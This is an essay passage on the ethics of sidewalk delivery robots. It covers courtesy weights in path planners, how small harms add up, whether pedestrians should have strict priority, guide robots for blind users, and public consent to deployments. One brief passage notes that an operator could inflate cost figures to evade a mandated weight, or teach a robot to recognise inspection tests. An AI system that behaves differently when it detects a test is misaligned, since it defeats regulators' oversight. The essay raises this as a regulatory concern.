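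The same assumption appears in tools for judging robots after the fact. In *Responsibility and Engagement*, Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025) measure how much each party helped to resolve or intensify a conflict over space. They compare each party's behaviour with continuing at constant velocity, a course they postulate each agent "has a right to follow". In simulated crowds, a robot that dodged only imminent collisions typically contributed about 3% of the avoidance, while one that used the same avoidance rules as the simulated pedestrians contributed about 33%.

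A parked robot never changes its velocity, so this metric would attribute the buildup of the conflict in Pittsburgh to the passage of time, not to the robot. The metric would also show that Ackerman alone resolved the conflict, which is more than the courtesy term reveals with the same baseline. Probst and colleagues warn that neither score directly shows who behaved well. For example, a pedestrian whom a robot overtakes from behind does nothing to avoid it, but nobody would blame her.

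### Courtesy among human drivers

Sun and colleagues also tested whether people drive as the formula describes. They took 153 left lane changes from video of Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, and used 100 of them to infer drivers' cost functions by inverse reinforcement learning, first with four selfish features (speed, comfort, progress toward the target lane and distance from other cars) and then with the courtesy term added. On the other 53 lane changes, a car planning with the courtesy term followed paths much closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind than a car planning without it.

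The extra term was almost certain to improve the fit to the first 100 lane changes, because it gave the model one more number to adjust. The improvement on lane changes that were not used to fit the model is better evidence that drivers take one another into account. Sun and colleagues pointed out that a model that describes human drivers well may not be what we want a car to optimise.

They suggested that designers might set λ higher than human drivers do, "particularly when they do not have passengers on board". A sidewalk robot never has a passenger, so this seems to support a high λ for delivery robots at all times. However, some of the robot's delay still falls on the customer waiting for the food. With no rider to keep comfortable, the robot can brake sharply, back up or wait through a whole light cycle in the rain, affecting only the delivery.

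### Social value orientation

Other engineers took their version of λ from psychology, where social value orientation measures how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, write it as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

An agent at 0° cares only about its own reward, one at 45° gives its own and the other's reward equal weight, and one at 90° cares only about the other's. An agent at −45° is competitive and will give something up to stay ahead. Studies typically find about 40% of people near 0° and 50% near 45°.

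Dividing the formula by cos φ gives own reward + tan φ × other's reward, so λ is tan φ. An angle of 45° gives both parties equal weight, or λ = 1. The threshold of 0.4 on the curb ramp corresponds to about 22°, so a robot could be less considerate than half of people and still let the wheelchair user through. The angle has no baseline, and the agent gets credit for making the other party better off, so the formula does not implicitly give the robot a right to carry on.

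Schwarting and colleagues mainly used the angle to predict other drivers' behavior. Their software tracked a car's motion, tried different values of φ and kept the one that best explained it. On 92 highway merges, this cut the error in predicted paths by 25% compared with a model that treated other cars as moving obstacles. Merging drivers were more competitive than those already in the lane. These results give social value orientation some support as a description of people, but they don't show which angle a machine should have.

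Engineers have still had to choose a range for this weight, which is an ethical choice even though it takes up only a few symbols in a methods section. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) combines the two approaches by replacing the other driver's reward with a courtesy term. It limits φ to between 0° and 45°, so its car never counts a driver's inconvenience for more than its own cost. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) allows φ to reach 90° when a vehicle meets a pedestrian, so that the vehicle will yield when it must to avoid danger.

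*Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (Sakamoto and Takeuchi, 2026) presents a more recent model, for robots that start conversations in public. The robot infers from a person's movements whether the person wants an encounter. Its consideration is represented by a parameter, ψ, which sets how quickly it adjusts its own tendency to seek an encounter to match. In virtual reality, 23 participants walked between poles past a robot that was trying to hand out objects. Over 54 trials, people strayed furthest from a direct path when ψ was lowest (a deviation of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.21 or 0.22 at the two higher settings), and they probably avoided that robot more as the walks went on.

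In the comparison condition, a robot that wandered at random, with no regard for anyone, scored 0.20, so it obstructed people no more than the most considerate robot did. The obstruction at low ψ seems to have come from the robot continuing to pursue people who didn't want it, which a delivery robot has no reason to do.

Sakamoto and Takeuchi did not look for the best value of ψ, which they think depends on the robot's role. They think an advertising robot in a mall may reasonably be more persistent than a guide in an airport. The weighing view can also account for the robot's role, but it does so through the robot's own costs. An urgent delivery raises the robot's cost of waiting but doesn't make the pedestrian's time worth less, so λ should stay the same.

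### Who sets the weight

Schwarting and colleagues mention that a vehicle's φ "can be specified as user input" or change with the situation, for example by becoming more competitive during a merge. For a delivery robot, the user would be the operator or the customer, and both gain from a low φ. Competition strengthens this incentive, since an operator that set a generous λ would deliver more slowly than a rival that didn't.

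A city could set one value for everybody. Some evidence from traffic suggests that uniformity itself helps. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV) considering courtesy, ethics* compared five courtesy strategies and found that for two of them, egoism and altruism, evenly spread courtesy worked better than uneven courtesy with the same average. Courteous vehicles could also benefit themselves, particularly in heavy traffic. The study simulated cars in lanes, and sidewalks may well be different.

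But an operator could easily evade a legal value of λ, because it also decides how to measure the robot's own cost. If a city required λ = 1, an operator could enter the robot's delay on the ramp as 80 instead of 8, and the robot would behave exactly as if λ were 0.1. The value of λ means little without the units and weights used for the other costs. In the test on human lane changes, λ was about 99,000 when the weight on reaching the target lane was 1, but this doesn't show that Californian drivers are unusually selfless.

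It would make more sense to regulate a robot's observable behaviour, specifically how many seconds of delay it accepts to spare a pedestrian one second. An inspector could measure this without seeing any code, by having people approach the robot in staged situations and recording when it gives way. Repeating the test after each software update would partly answer the objection that the public cannot see the weights and that they can change overnight, though an operator might learn to recognise the tests.

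Cities might also ask people how much weight a robot should give bystanders' costs relative to its own. In one of the experiments in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants stated how high the risk to pedestrians would have to be before a car should endanger its driver to protect them. The threshold rose with the risk to the driver, but by a smaller amount. This may reflect equal concern for everyone involved rather than a preference for pedestrians. The first experiment in the series set one driver against five pedestrians, and if this one did too, equal concern for all six people would make the threshold rise by one fifth as much as the driver's risk.

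In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) surveyed a representative sample in Germany about ordinary driving and found that participants would take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This suggests the public would want a robot to give bystanders' interests some weight, but it doesn't establish how much a blocked ramp should count against a customer's cold noodles.

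### Comparing one person's cost with another's

Even with an agreed rate for weighing bystanders' losses against the robot's, someone has to measure those losses. Lost time is easy to measure, but a planner that counted only time would put Ackerman's loss in Pittsburgh close to zero, leaving out the painful jolt and the risk of getting stuck.

Engineers have begun to estimate discomfort directly. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had volunteers meet a robot one at a time and report how comfortable they felt. Most of the measures of motion they studied, including the closest distance and the projected time to collision, correlated moderately with comfort. The best predictor combined them all and had an odds ratio of 3.67, meaning that the odds of a person feeling comfortable were roughly 3.67 times as high when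 it predicted comfort as when it didn't. This would help a robot decide how much room to leave when passing, but it would help less when the robot is standing still in the one place a person needs. Errors in such estimates matter even more when a robot learns to make them by watching crowds.

Comparing one person's discomfort with another's is also an old philosophical problem, because nobody can measure directly which is greater. Economists often use what people would pay to avoid a discomfort, but a rich customer would pay more for a hot dinner than a poor pedestrian could pay for a clear path. The robot's planning software has to use some convention, and any convention will favour some people over others.

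### Bystanders as extra principals

A more radical way to count bystanders would be to treat them as people the robot works for. Computer scientists have studied robots with several masters as "multi-principal assistance games". In an ordinary assistance game, a robot serves one person and has to learn that person's preferences from what they do. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to any number of people with conflicting preferences.

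The robot needs a rule for combining what its operator and bystanders want. It can maximise either the sum of everyone's payoffs or the payoff of whoever does worst. Maximising the sum often favours compromises that are nobody's first choice. Suppose one person rates three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another rates them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, although neither person likes it best. Waiting two metres behind a curb ramp may be such a compromise. The operator would prefer the robot to wait in the ramp, and a wheelchair user would prefer it not to be on the corner at all, but both can accept it waiting behind the ramp.

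For part of their analysis, Fickinger and colleagues make people's payoffs comparable by assuming that each person's payoffs across the available options add up to the same total. This keeps people with stronger feelings from dominating the sum across people. It also means that nobody can have more than that total at stake in a decision, so a customer who cares only about a hot meal can count as much as a pedestrian who risks an injury.

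People may also misrepresent what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to robots that learn from several people's demonstrations. Any learning method that nobody can profit from gaming must limit the robot to two possible outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random between methods of those types. A common technique, which tries to match the average of the demonstrations, is easy to game. People can pull the average their way by exaggerating how much they like something, and a computer can quickly work out how much to exaggerate.

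They propose learning from behaviour that has consequences for the people who demonstrate it. People who have to live with the results of their demonstration have less reason to fake it, and if those results matter enough to them, honesty becomes their best strategy. Pedestrians mostly meet this condition. Marvin, for example, can make a robot wait for 10 to 15 minutes only by standing there herself. The operator doesn't meet it, because it can enter any figure it likes for the cost of a delay without losing any time.

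Making bystanders principals would probably go too far. Their interests would count equally in the sum, and the baseline would be removed, since a robot has to help its principals as well as avoid imposing costs on them. A passer-by with heavy bags might gain more from borrowing the robot than the customer would lose, and a robot that maximised the total would have to offer its help. No company would run a delivery service on those terms. In the models, every principal also shows the robot what they want, while a pedestrian may meet it only once, for a few seconds.

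A robot can also err by ignoring some people's costs altogether. In one simulation, Sun and colleagues programmed a car to be courteous to one human driver but not to a third car. When the weight on courtesy (λ) was high enough, the courteous car backed up to block the third car until the driver had safely passed. On a sidewalk, a robot that deferred to the person in front of it could similarly shift the inconvenience to the person behind it.

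### When small losses add up

The most serious difficulty for this view is that it adds up everyone's losses. Suppose the robot on the curb ramp has ten orders waiting, and each of the ten customers loses 8 units if it moves off. With an absent robot as the baseline, moving now counts as a loss of 80 and staying still as a loss of 20λ, so the robot moves only if λ is above 4. At λ = 1, where everyone's loss counts equally, three customers are enough to keep it on the ramp. The wheelchair user then has to climb the curb so that a few meals don't get cold, although no customer would lose even half as much as she does.

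The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known example of the problem in 1998. A technician trapped in a television station is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Most people think they should interrupt it, however many viewers there are. The viewers' combined disappointment is large, but no single person suffers all of it.

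The difficulty arises even with one customer, because planners also weigh possible delays by their probability. In the earlier example of a robot waiting for a signal, using the ramp saved two seconds but could delay someone by 40. If the chance of blocking anyone were 4% instead of 10%, the robot would use the ramp. Over a hundred such stops, customers would save 200 seconds in total and four wheelchair users would lose 160. Because the total saving is larger, the robot would do the same the next day, quite possibly delaying the same four people.

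*Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) combines the rewards of all the other road users into one figure and looks for the angle φ, between selfishness and altruism, that gives the best result for the group. A single figure for the group can't show whether the improvement left one person worse off.

Refusing to add up small harms across people would also hurt bystanders, since most of what robots do to them is minor. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces such as airports, found that people usually walk around a robot that blocks or slows them and continue on their way, slightly frustrated. If only large losses mattered, a robot that delayed two hundred people by two seconds each would have done nothing wrong.

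Defenders of weighing can still add up the losses but give grave ones extra weight, for example by squaring each loss. The wheelchair user's 20 becomes 400 and each customer's 8 becomes 64, so at λ = 1 it takes seven customers, rather than three, to justify holding the ramp. With cubes it takes sixteen. The change helps even more where the harm is unlikely. A 4% chance of a loss of 40 counts as 64 (4% of 1,600), while the two seconds saved count as only 4. The robot would stay off the ramp unless the chance of blocking someone fell below one in 400. Still, enough customers will always outweigh the wheelchair user, and raising the number required will not satisfy a critic who thinks the number of customers should not matter.

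A cap on each bystander's loss would satisfy that critic. The planner could weigh losses as before but reject any plan that leaves a bystander with a loss above, say, 15. The robot could then not stay on the ramp, however many orders were waiting. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has defended a related idea, that smaller claims should count against a larger one only if they are comparable in size. If a customer's loss had to be at least half the wheelchair user's to count, a loss of 8 would be too small, and ten thousand such customers could not outweigh her.

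Both rules have sharp cutoffs. At 11 units, a customer's loss would suddenly count in full, and two customers' losses would outweigh the bystander's. A robot would also have to use a camera to tell a loss of 14 from a loss of 16, and someone would have to publicly justify the number 15. A low cap would at least err in favor of the person who had no say in the delivery, and a cap of zero would give people on the sidewalk strict priority.

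## The view that people on the sidewalk come first

Most people already accept a cap of zero for some uses of the sidewalk, so it is less extreme than it sounds. A shop may not stack boxes on a curb ramp, even if its customers gain more from the boxes than two wheelchair users lose by going the long way round. On this view, people also come before a delivery robot, because the robot is there for a company's business and the sidewalk is there for people to move about.

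Carolyn Marvin, the protester in Philadelphia, holds a version of this view. According to the Hindustan Times, she told CNN that people gave up the streets to cars long ago, and said, "I don't think we should surrender the sidewalks to machines". The comparison helps explain why people who hold this view are reluctant to accept even small losses, since pedestrians lost the roadway gradually and each step could be defended as a gain in efficiency.

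### Ramps that people fought for

Haben Girma, a deafblind disability rights lawyer, met one of Starship's robots in 2020, soon after the city council of Mountain View, California, voted to allow them. In *The robots occupying our sidewalks*, she writes that she and her guide dog Mylo overtook the robot, walked on about ten feet, stopped and turned around. The robot stopped about a foot from the dog's nose. She waited for it to back up, "but the rascal remained rooted to the spot", and in the end she walked around it.

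Girma partly staged this encounter, and it inconvenienced her very little, but a wheelchair user on a narrow sidewalk would have needed the robot to move.

Girma also recalls that disabled activists protested against inaccessible sidewalks in the 1960s and 1970s, and later used the ADA to make cities install curb cuts and repair broken sidewalks. A company whose robots block those curb cuts takes away some of the access the activists won.

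This history gives the argument much of its force, but it can't establish priority by itself. Parents with strollers didn't campaign for curb ramps either, and nobody thinks they should have to wait for everyone else. The stronger reason is that some people have no alternative to the sidewalk. A company can send a cyclist if its robot can't get down a street, but a wheelchair user who can't get up a ramp is stuck in the road. Living Streets, a British charity for people who walk, argues in *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* that for blind people, wheelchair users and many older pedestrians "the pavement is the only safe route available to them". It adds that a white cane or guide dog can't reliably detect the robots.

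In *Robots, Regulation, and the Changing Nature of Public Space* (2020), the legal scholar Kristen Thomasen argues that robots "should never be prioritized over human access to public spaces". She draws on legal geography, the study of how laws shape places, for the idea that a legally public space isn't fully public unless people can get in and use it. A robot on a curb ramp therefore makes that corner less public for a wheelchair user, even though the law hasn't changed. Thomasen wrote about Canadian law and addressed lawmakers, so applying her principle to a robot's path planner goes further than she did.

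She also warns that a city can keep people and robots apart by removing the people. If robots keep getting stuck among people standing on a sidewalk, lawmakers may be tempted to ban loitering there. The ban would affect homeless people most, because they have few other places to be. The geographer Nicholas Blomley, whom Thomasen cites, found that when regulators care mostly about keeping pedestrians moving, the law can treat a person begging much like a badly placed newspaper box.

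In San Francisco, an animal charity used a 400-pound security robot to discourage a homeless encampment near its building. After public protest, the city ordered the charity to stop using the robot on the sidewalk and threatened a fine of $1,000 a day.

Marvin's arrest showed that police can also remove someone from a robot's path without any new law. She was there to protest, unlike someone who simply needs a place to stand. But Thomasen especially wants to protect public space as a place for expression, and on her principle the delivery alone would be a poor reason to move anyone. The objection is that one determined person could then stop any delivery. According to Hunt, some people Marvin meets think her protest is unfair to customers who have paid.

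### Strict priority in a planner

The view can be stated as a two-step rule. Let T(p) be the delivery time on path p, C_i(p) the burden that path places on bystander i, and B_i that person's burden if the robot were absent.

1. Keep only the paths for which C_i(p) ≤ B_i for every bystander i.
2. Among those paths, choose the one with the smallest T(p).

The philosopher John Rawls put basic liberties ahead of economic gains in this way. He called the ranking "lexical" because it works like dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. The first step checks each person separately, so a benefit to one pedestrian can't make up for a loss to another. Customers matter only in the second step, so the result of the first is the same whether ten or ten thousand of them are waiting. Even a very high λ would only approximate this, since enough customers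 could still outweigh the bystander.

Thomasen's warning shows a gap in the rule. If the city has cleared a sidewalk of people, there are no bystanders left to check, so every path passes the first step. The baseline therefore has to be how people used the street before the robots came, including those who sat or slept there.

The rule also needs a fallback for when no harmless path is left, as may happen if somebody appears when the robot is already halfway through a narrow gap. The natural fallback is to choose the path on which the worst-affected person loses least, and to consider delivery time only to break ties.

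Risk is a harder problem, because someone may always come around a corner, and the robot could never set out if the first step required certainty that nobody would lose anything. But wherever the limit on risk is set, several acts that each stay within it can together exceed it. If the robot allows a 1% chance of blocking someone at each stop, the chance of blocking at least one person over a hundred independent stops is about 63%. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this objection to absolute moral rules in 2006.

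One solution is to make rules about the robot's actions instead of their possible results. For example, a robot can always follow a rule against waiting on ramps that its map shows correctly, even though it can't ensure that nobody is ever delayed.

### Ramps, gaps and narrow sidewalks

A robot that weighed its operator's time against the risk of blocking pedestrians would wait in a curb ramp to save two seconds if the chance of blocking someone was only 4%. If pedestrians had strict priority, it would wait behind the ramp however small the chance.

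The robot still has to drive over the curb ramp to cross the street, so it should enter the ramp only if it can get clear before anyone else arrives. If clearing the ramp takes four seconds and a wheelchair user might approach at 1.5 metres per second, the robot should wait whenever someone who may need the ramp is within six metres. It should also wait for anyone already crossing the street toward the ramp, at any distance, because they can't safely stop in the road.

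At the café, the robot would take the extra second to go around, leaving the gap to the man with the walker. If he appeared when it was already inside, it would back out. Robots can do this at least sometimes. Camron Bridgford, a consultant who worked on a robot pilot in four cities, told Next City that she had watched two of them block each other outside a Miami restaurant until one backed out. Serve Robotics has a similar stated policy that its robots slow down around people and "reroute whenever possible" on congested or blocked sidewalks. Strict priority would remove "whenever possible", since a robot that can't find another route should wait somewhere harmless or go home.

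Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) calls it reasonable for people to ask, before a launch, what happens when a robot and a wheelchair meet on a narrow path. David Rodriguez of Robot.com says the robot shouldn't be there, which is the answer that best fits strict priority. "We have come to understand that sidewalks are sacred," he told Next City, and said it wouldn't be "respectful" to use one where a robot and a wheelchair couldn't pass each other.

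Rodriguez wouldn't give a minimum sidewalk width, but one can be worked out. A wheelchair needs a clear path of about 36 inches, so the sidewalk must be at least 36 inches wider than the robot, plus a few inches for steering errors. The widest robot that Pennsylvania allows would need 68 inches, not counting the allowance for steering. On a five-foot sidewalk, only a robot narrower than 24 inches would qualify.

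The measurement has to be of the clear width, excluding space taken up by poles, bins and café tables. Robot.com already surveys sidewalks in Washington, D.C., and Arlington, Virginia, where it collected about 35,000 data points last year on obstructions and defects. A company that can do that could probably also record clear widths and publish the minimum it uses.

A looser rule would let robots use narrow sidewalks that have places to pass. Federal accessibility standards call for a passing space at least every 200 feet where an accessible route is less than 60 inches wide. A robot could enter such a stretch if it saw nobody ahead and return to the nearest passing space if somebody appeared. But a person who came out of a doorway halfway along might have to wait more than 20 seconds while the robot reversed 100 feet at walking pace. Strict priority therefore favours Rodriguez's simpler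 rule.

Even that width rule covers only one robot at a time, so a rule for a fleet would also need to limit how many can be on a block at once. In Chicago's Lincoln Park, a dozen Coco robots bunched up and blocked a narrow sidewalk, according to Dir.bg's *Дузина роботи блокираха тротоар в Чикаго след необичаен технически проблем*. The Bulgarian news site reported that a runner who squeezed through said people unable to move quickly could not have passed. One commenter on her video called the scene a nightmare for someone with a disability. Coco blamed a technical fault, apologised and had the robots moving again within minutes.

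These rules would keep robots out of some neighbourhoods. *On the Practicalities of Robots in Public Spaces* tests a framework for regulating sidewalk delivery robots and looks for "the most robust set of regulation that still results in a viable product". Someone who believes in strict priority would object to the condition that the product remain viable. If a robot can't operate on a street without blocking people, then on this view the company has no viable product for that street, and the city has no duty to relax the rules to give it one.

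### Whether every delay counts

Strict priority for pedestrians goes too far if taken literally. A pedestrian who turns a shoulder to let a robot by loses half a second. On a busy sidewalk, nearly every path would delay somebody that much, so a robot that had to avoid all such delays would hardly move.

People on foot also delay each other all day, and they are still allowed to use the sidewalk. A courier walking from the same restaurant would cause the same half-second delay. Someone could reply that pedestrians make room for one another because each gets the same allowance in return, and that the courier is a member of the public while the robot isn't. That is a good reason for the robot to step aside when either it or the pedestrian could, but it doesn't show that half a second of a stranger's time matters more than a delivery that may be somebody's only hot meal of the day.

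A threshold version gives people on the sidewalk strict priority for passage and safety, but not for convenience. The planner first rejects any path that would endanger someone or force them to leave the sidewalk, turn back, ask for help or wait more than a few seconds. Among the remaining paths, it minimises delivery time plus λ times the small inconveniences, as the weighing view recommends. Strict priority clearly covers Ackerman's encounter but probably not Girma's, since Girma could walk around the robot without trouble.

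But the same robot in the same place could have stopped someone else completely. Software can only guess who that would be, so it would be safer to plan for the person who would have the most difficulty. If a wheelchair couldn't get through, the robot should treat the way as blocked, whoever is coming. It would sometimes move for people who could easily have gone around, but that seems better than having to classify them.

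Small delays can also add up. A wait of five seconds is trivial, but someone who met 40 robots a day would lose over three minutes. If she began to avoid the street because of them, she would have lost the use of it, even though no single robot had caused the loss. A threshold for each encounter doesn't account for this, which is another reason to limit the number of robots on a street.

Many philosophers who believe in rights think that a right can give way when enough is at stake, so there is also a case for letting some urgent deliveries take priority over pedestrians. A robot carrying a defibrillator to someone whose heart had stopped should surely be allowed to hold up a wheelchair user for 20 seconds, though not to put her in danger. It would be difficult to keep companies from stretching the exception. An ambulance has priority by law, and people who hear its siren know why they should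 move. An operator that marked its own orders as urgent would have no such authority.

### When the robot is guiding a blind person

So far the bystander has usually been more vulnerable than the person the robot serves. A robot that leads a blind person through a crowd reverses this, because that person may be stranded if the robot always gives way.

*Beyond Omakase* (Kamikubo, Kayukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a guide robot built into a suitcase, carried out at a museum in Japan. *Omakase* is Japanese for leaving the choice to someone else. Thirteen blind or low-vision participants each followed the robot along four routes on which two actors at some point blocked the way completely. The robot put safety first, so it often stopped in crowds, a common failure that engineers call the "freezing robot problem". Participants could wait, ask what was going on or take charge.

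When people standing still blocked the way, 91% of participants' commands were attempts to ask or alert them. In most of these, the participants spoke for themselves instead of having the robot do it. Ten of the 13 said they preferred to take the lead in asking. One participant thought the robot should give warnings only when something was urgent, and explained, "I don't feel I have the right to assert myself that much." A designer can learn from this how the robot should behave for him to be comfortable using it. It is weaker evidence about what he is owed, because people who often have to ask strangers for room may come to expect too little.

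Preferences changed somewhat with practice. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) had six blind people use a similar robot over three weeks. Participants could press a button to make the robot say, "Excuse me, please move." They came to use the button more in noisy or crowded places and spoke for themselves in quieter ones. Some visitors stepped aside at once, while others misunderstood. A suitcase-shaped robot is less recognisable than a white cane, so bystanders may not realise that the person holding it is blind.

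Both studies were small and took place among museum visitors, who are probably in less of a hurry than commuters. They were also designed to find out what blind users want, not how much those users inconvenience the people around them. Still, it is hard to believe that making a visitor step aside for a moment wrongs them.

The strict rule seems to imply otherwise, but that depends on what "if the robot were absent" means. If only the robot disappeared, the blind person would still be making her way through the same crowd, with a cane or a dog. Kamikubo and colleagues interviewed 14 blind people about how they handle crowds without such a robot, and the methods included asking for help and tapping a cane to alert others. On this reading, a robot that says "excuse me" imposes little more on the crowd than its user would have anyway.

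The other reading, which imagines the sidewalk without either her or the robot, can't be right, because it treats a blind person's presence in public as a burden on everyone else. Its basis may be that she would have stayed at home without the robot, and every step aside would then count as a loss that the robot caused. A guide robot is better understood as a mobility aid, like a powered wheelchair, and its user as one of the people who come first.

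Strict priority doesn't settle what she owes other people on the sidewalk, who have the same standing as she does. In one situation Hata and colleagues illustrate, a user had the robot ask people with a stroller to move. A participant in the earlier study, who has low vision, said that when he meets people with strollers, canes or wheelchairs, "both parties adjust slightly to create a path for each other". Ranking principals over bystanders, or bystanders over principals, would not improve on that.

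### Role or need

A housebound customer waiting for a dinner delivery is a harder case, because he isn't on the sidewalk. If priority depends on whether someone is a passerby or a customer, a healthy jogger comes before him. Ranking people by need would put him ahead of the jogger, though perhaps not ahead of a wheelchair user at a ramp.

Part of the case for setting priority by role instead of need is that bystanders never agreed to the robot and usually get nothing from it. Role is also much easier to apply. A robot can detect that someone is on the sidewalk but not who needs what, and information about a customer's need would reach it only through the operator, which profits from speed. If a customer's need could justify blocking people, every company would have a reason to claim that many of its customers were needy.

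Girma's experience is a reason to be cautious about claims that delivery robots help disabled customers. She thought contactless delivery might be useful to blind people, but when she tried Starship's app in 2020, it didn't work with VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader. The app may have improved since, but a company can hardly justify blocking sidewalks by pointing to disabled customers if those customers can't place an order.

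The case for need starts from the reasons for giving pedestrians priority, which were largely about protecting people whom a blocked ramp would hurt badly and who had no other way to go. Those people are just as vulnerable when they order groceries. A rule that makes a disabled man wait for his medicine so that a jogger needn't slow down therefore defeats much of its purpose.

Thomasen's second principle is that when robots make a public space easier to reach, lawmakers should be careful not to let some people use them while excluding others. Her example is a drone ban over the protests at Standing Rock in North Dakota, which grounded protesters' drones but allowed those of the police. She accepts that her two principles can conflict. In those cases, she would first ask why the space is so inaccessible that some people need a robot to reach it, and would allow the robot only temporarily,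 if at all. This is sensible when the underlying problem is a missing ramp, but less helpful to someone whose illness would keep him indoors even if the sidewalk were repaired.

Some robots could serve the people they pass. Carnegie Mellon University's *Robots Could Clear Snow, Assist at Crosswalks, Monitor Sidewalks for Traffic* reports on a project in which disabled people and roboticists imagined "public service robots" that would clear snow or debris and give directions. A snowplough robot might delay a wheelchair user for a minute but leave her a clear sidewalk for days. If only that minute counts, strict priority for passersby would forbid the work, even though she gains most from it. Counting the whole week would solve the problem, as long as the person delayed is also the one who benefits. A delivery company couldn't use this argument to justify delaying her, because the delivery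 benefits someone else.

A robot's priorities can depend on both people's roles and their needs. Robots should not endanger anyone on the sidewalk or block their way, whatever that person's needs, because a robot can follow this rule without knowing anything about them. Need can then affect smaller burdens, for instance by giving extra weight to deliveries for people certified by a public body as unable to go out. US transit agencies already certify disabled riders for special services, so this wouldn't depend on the operator's word. A robot bringing a housebound man his dinner could then make a jogger wait three seconds at a narrow gap, but it would still have to move off a ramp for a wheelchair user.

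## The view that the public must agree before robots are deployed

A robot that always moves off a ramp for a wheelchair user does so because someone at a company chose that rule, and the people on the sidewalk had no say in it.

In an interview published by MyJoyOnline, Ardy Kassakhian, a city councillor in Glendale, California, objected that "no one asked us for permission to use the sidewalks for this business enterprise" after robots appeared in the city's downtown. He was also worried because the sidewalks are fairly narrow and he had seen a robot and an elderly person in a "stand-off".

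On this view, deploying robots without the public's agreement is wrong even if the robots behave perfectly. A man who borrows his neighbour's car without asking does something wrong even if he returns it clean with a full tank, because the decision wasn't his to make. Likewise, a company has no right to decide how much danger and inconvenience people should put up with on public sidewalks. It is also badly placed to judge, because it keeps the profit while other people bear the risk.

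The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that putting someone at risk is justified only if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also works to that person's advantage. A large total benefit is not enough. Ordinary traffic may pass this test, because most of the people cars endanger also travel by car or bus. Delivery robots pass it less easily, because they also endanger people such as Tomko who can't use the service. Hansson's test doesn't require consent, but asking people is a good way to find out whether an arrangement works to their advantage.

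### Kinds of consent on a sidewalk

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, proposed consent as a topic for research on human-robot interaction. They started from tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass and battery, because consent can distinguish a dinner guest from a trespasser. Several of the forms of consent they describe could apply to robots on a sidewalk, with very different results.

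A person gives explicit consent by saying or signalling that she agrees. A pedestrian can consent to a single manoeuvre this way, by waving a robot through a gap, but no operator could get explicit consent from everyone on the street for the robot to be there. A robot that passed 200 people on a trip and stopped each of them for five seconds to ask would take nearly 17 minutes of their time in total, and any one of them could end the trip by refusing. Responding to an explicit refusal is more practical. Sarathy and colleagues think a robot needs a way to interrupt even its automatic behaviour when someone withholds consent, so a raised hand could make it stop or back away.

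Tacit consent is the consent people supposedly give by going along with something. John Locke wrote in 1689 that merely travelling on a highway amounts to tacit consent to a country's government. David Hume replied in 1748 that we might as well say a man who wakes up aboard a ship consents to the captain's authority by staying, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A pedestrian who keeps using a sidewalk after the robots arrive is in much the same position, because she can avoid them only by giving up the sidewalk.

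Stepping aside for a robot is also poor evidence of agreement, because people may do it by instinct. Josh Robertson, who started a petition against Chicago's delivery robots, said that when one approached, "we instinctively got out of its way", quoted in CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*.

The law sometimes excuses a person who wrongly but reasonably believed somebody consented. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a man who bumps into someone while moving through a busy restaurant, where custom makes the belief reasonable. The same custom probably covers a robot that makes a pedestrian turn a shoulder, but it doesn't cover one parked on a ramp. Sarathy and colleagues also describe reluctant consent, in which a taxi passenger keeps quiet while the driver takes her through a part of town she associates with past trauma. They think the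 driver should take her reluctance into account even if the law doesn't require it. A jogger who dislikes robots can often cross the street, but a wheelchair user may have no other accessible route, so her silence is much weaker evidence that she agrees.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under fair terms. One way to work it out is to imagine people choosing rules before they know whether they will be customers, couriers or wheelchair users. They would probably accept some robots, since they might turn out to be ill at home and need groceries, but refuse any that could strand them in the road. This exercise is useful for drafting rules but is a weak substitute for asking people. Ronald Dworkin pointed out in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, and the company would usually be the one imagining what people would accept. The closest legal idea, presumed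 consent, is a demanding standard. Sarathy and colleagues give the examples of pushing a child out of the way of traffic and tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions.

Chicago alderman Daniel La Spata surveyed residents about expanding delivery robots' territory in his ward. He received more than 750 responses, and nearly 84% "strongly disagreed" with sharing the sidewalks with the robots, according to CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority*. People chose whether to respond, and the ward has more than 50,000 residents, so the share of all residents who strongly disagree could be much lower. Still, the result is a reason to doubt any company that assumes residents would agree to the robots.

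That leaves collective consent, which people give through elected bodies. Councils already decide this way about bus lanes and café tables, and they can reverse their decisions. But people who lose the vote have to live with the result. Sarathy and colleagues describe something similar in law, called constructive consent, which lets a police officer keep a driver at the scene of an accident even if the driver objects. They call it controversial because it overrides what the person wants. Visitors and children also use the sidewalk but have no vote. Collective consent doesn't mean that each person affected has agreed, but it is the only kind of consent a city could realistically obtain before the robots arrive.

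### Pilots as experiments on the public

A council can't know exactly what it is agreeing to until it has seen some robots on its streets, which is the usual argument for a pilot. But a pilot is also an experiment on people who haven't agreed to take part.

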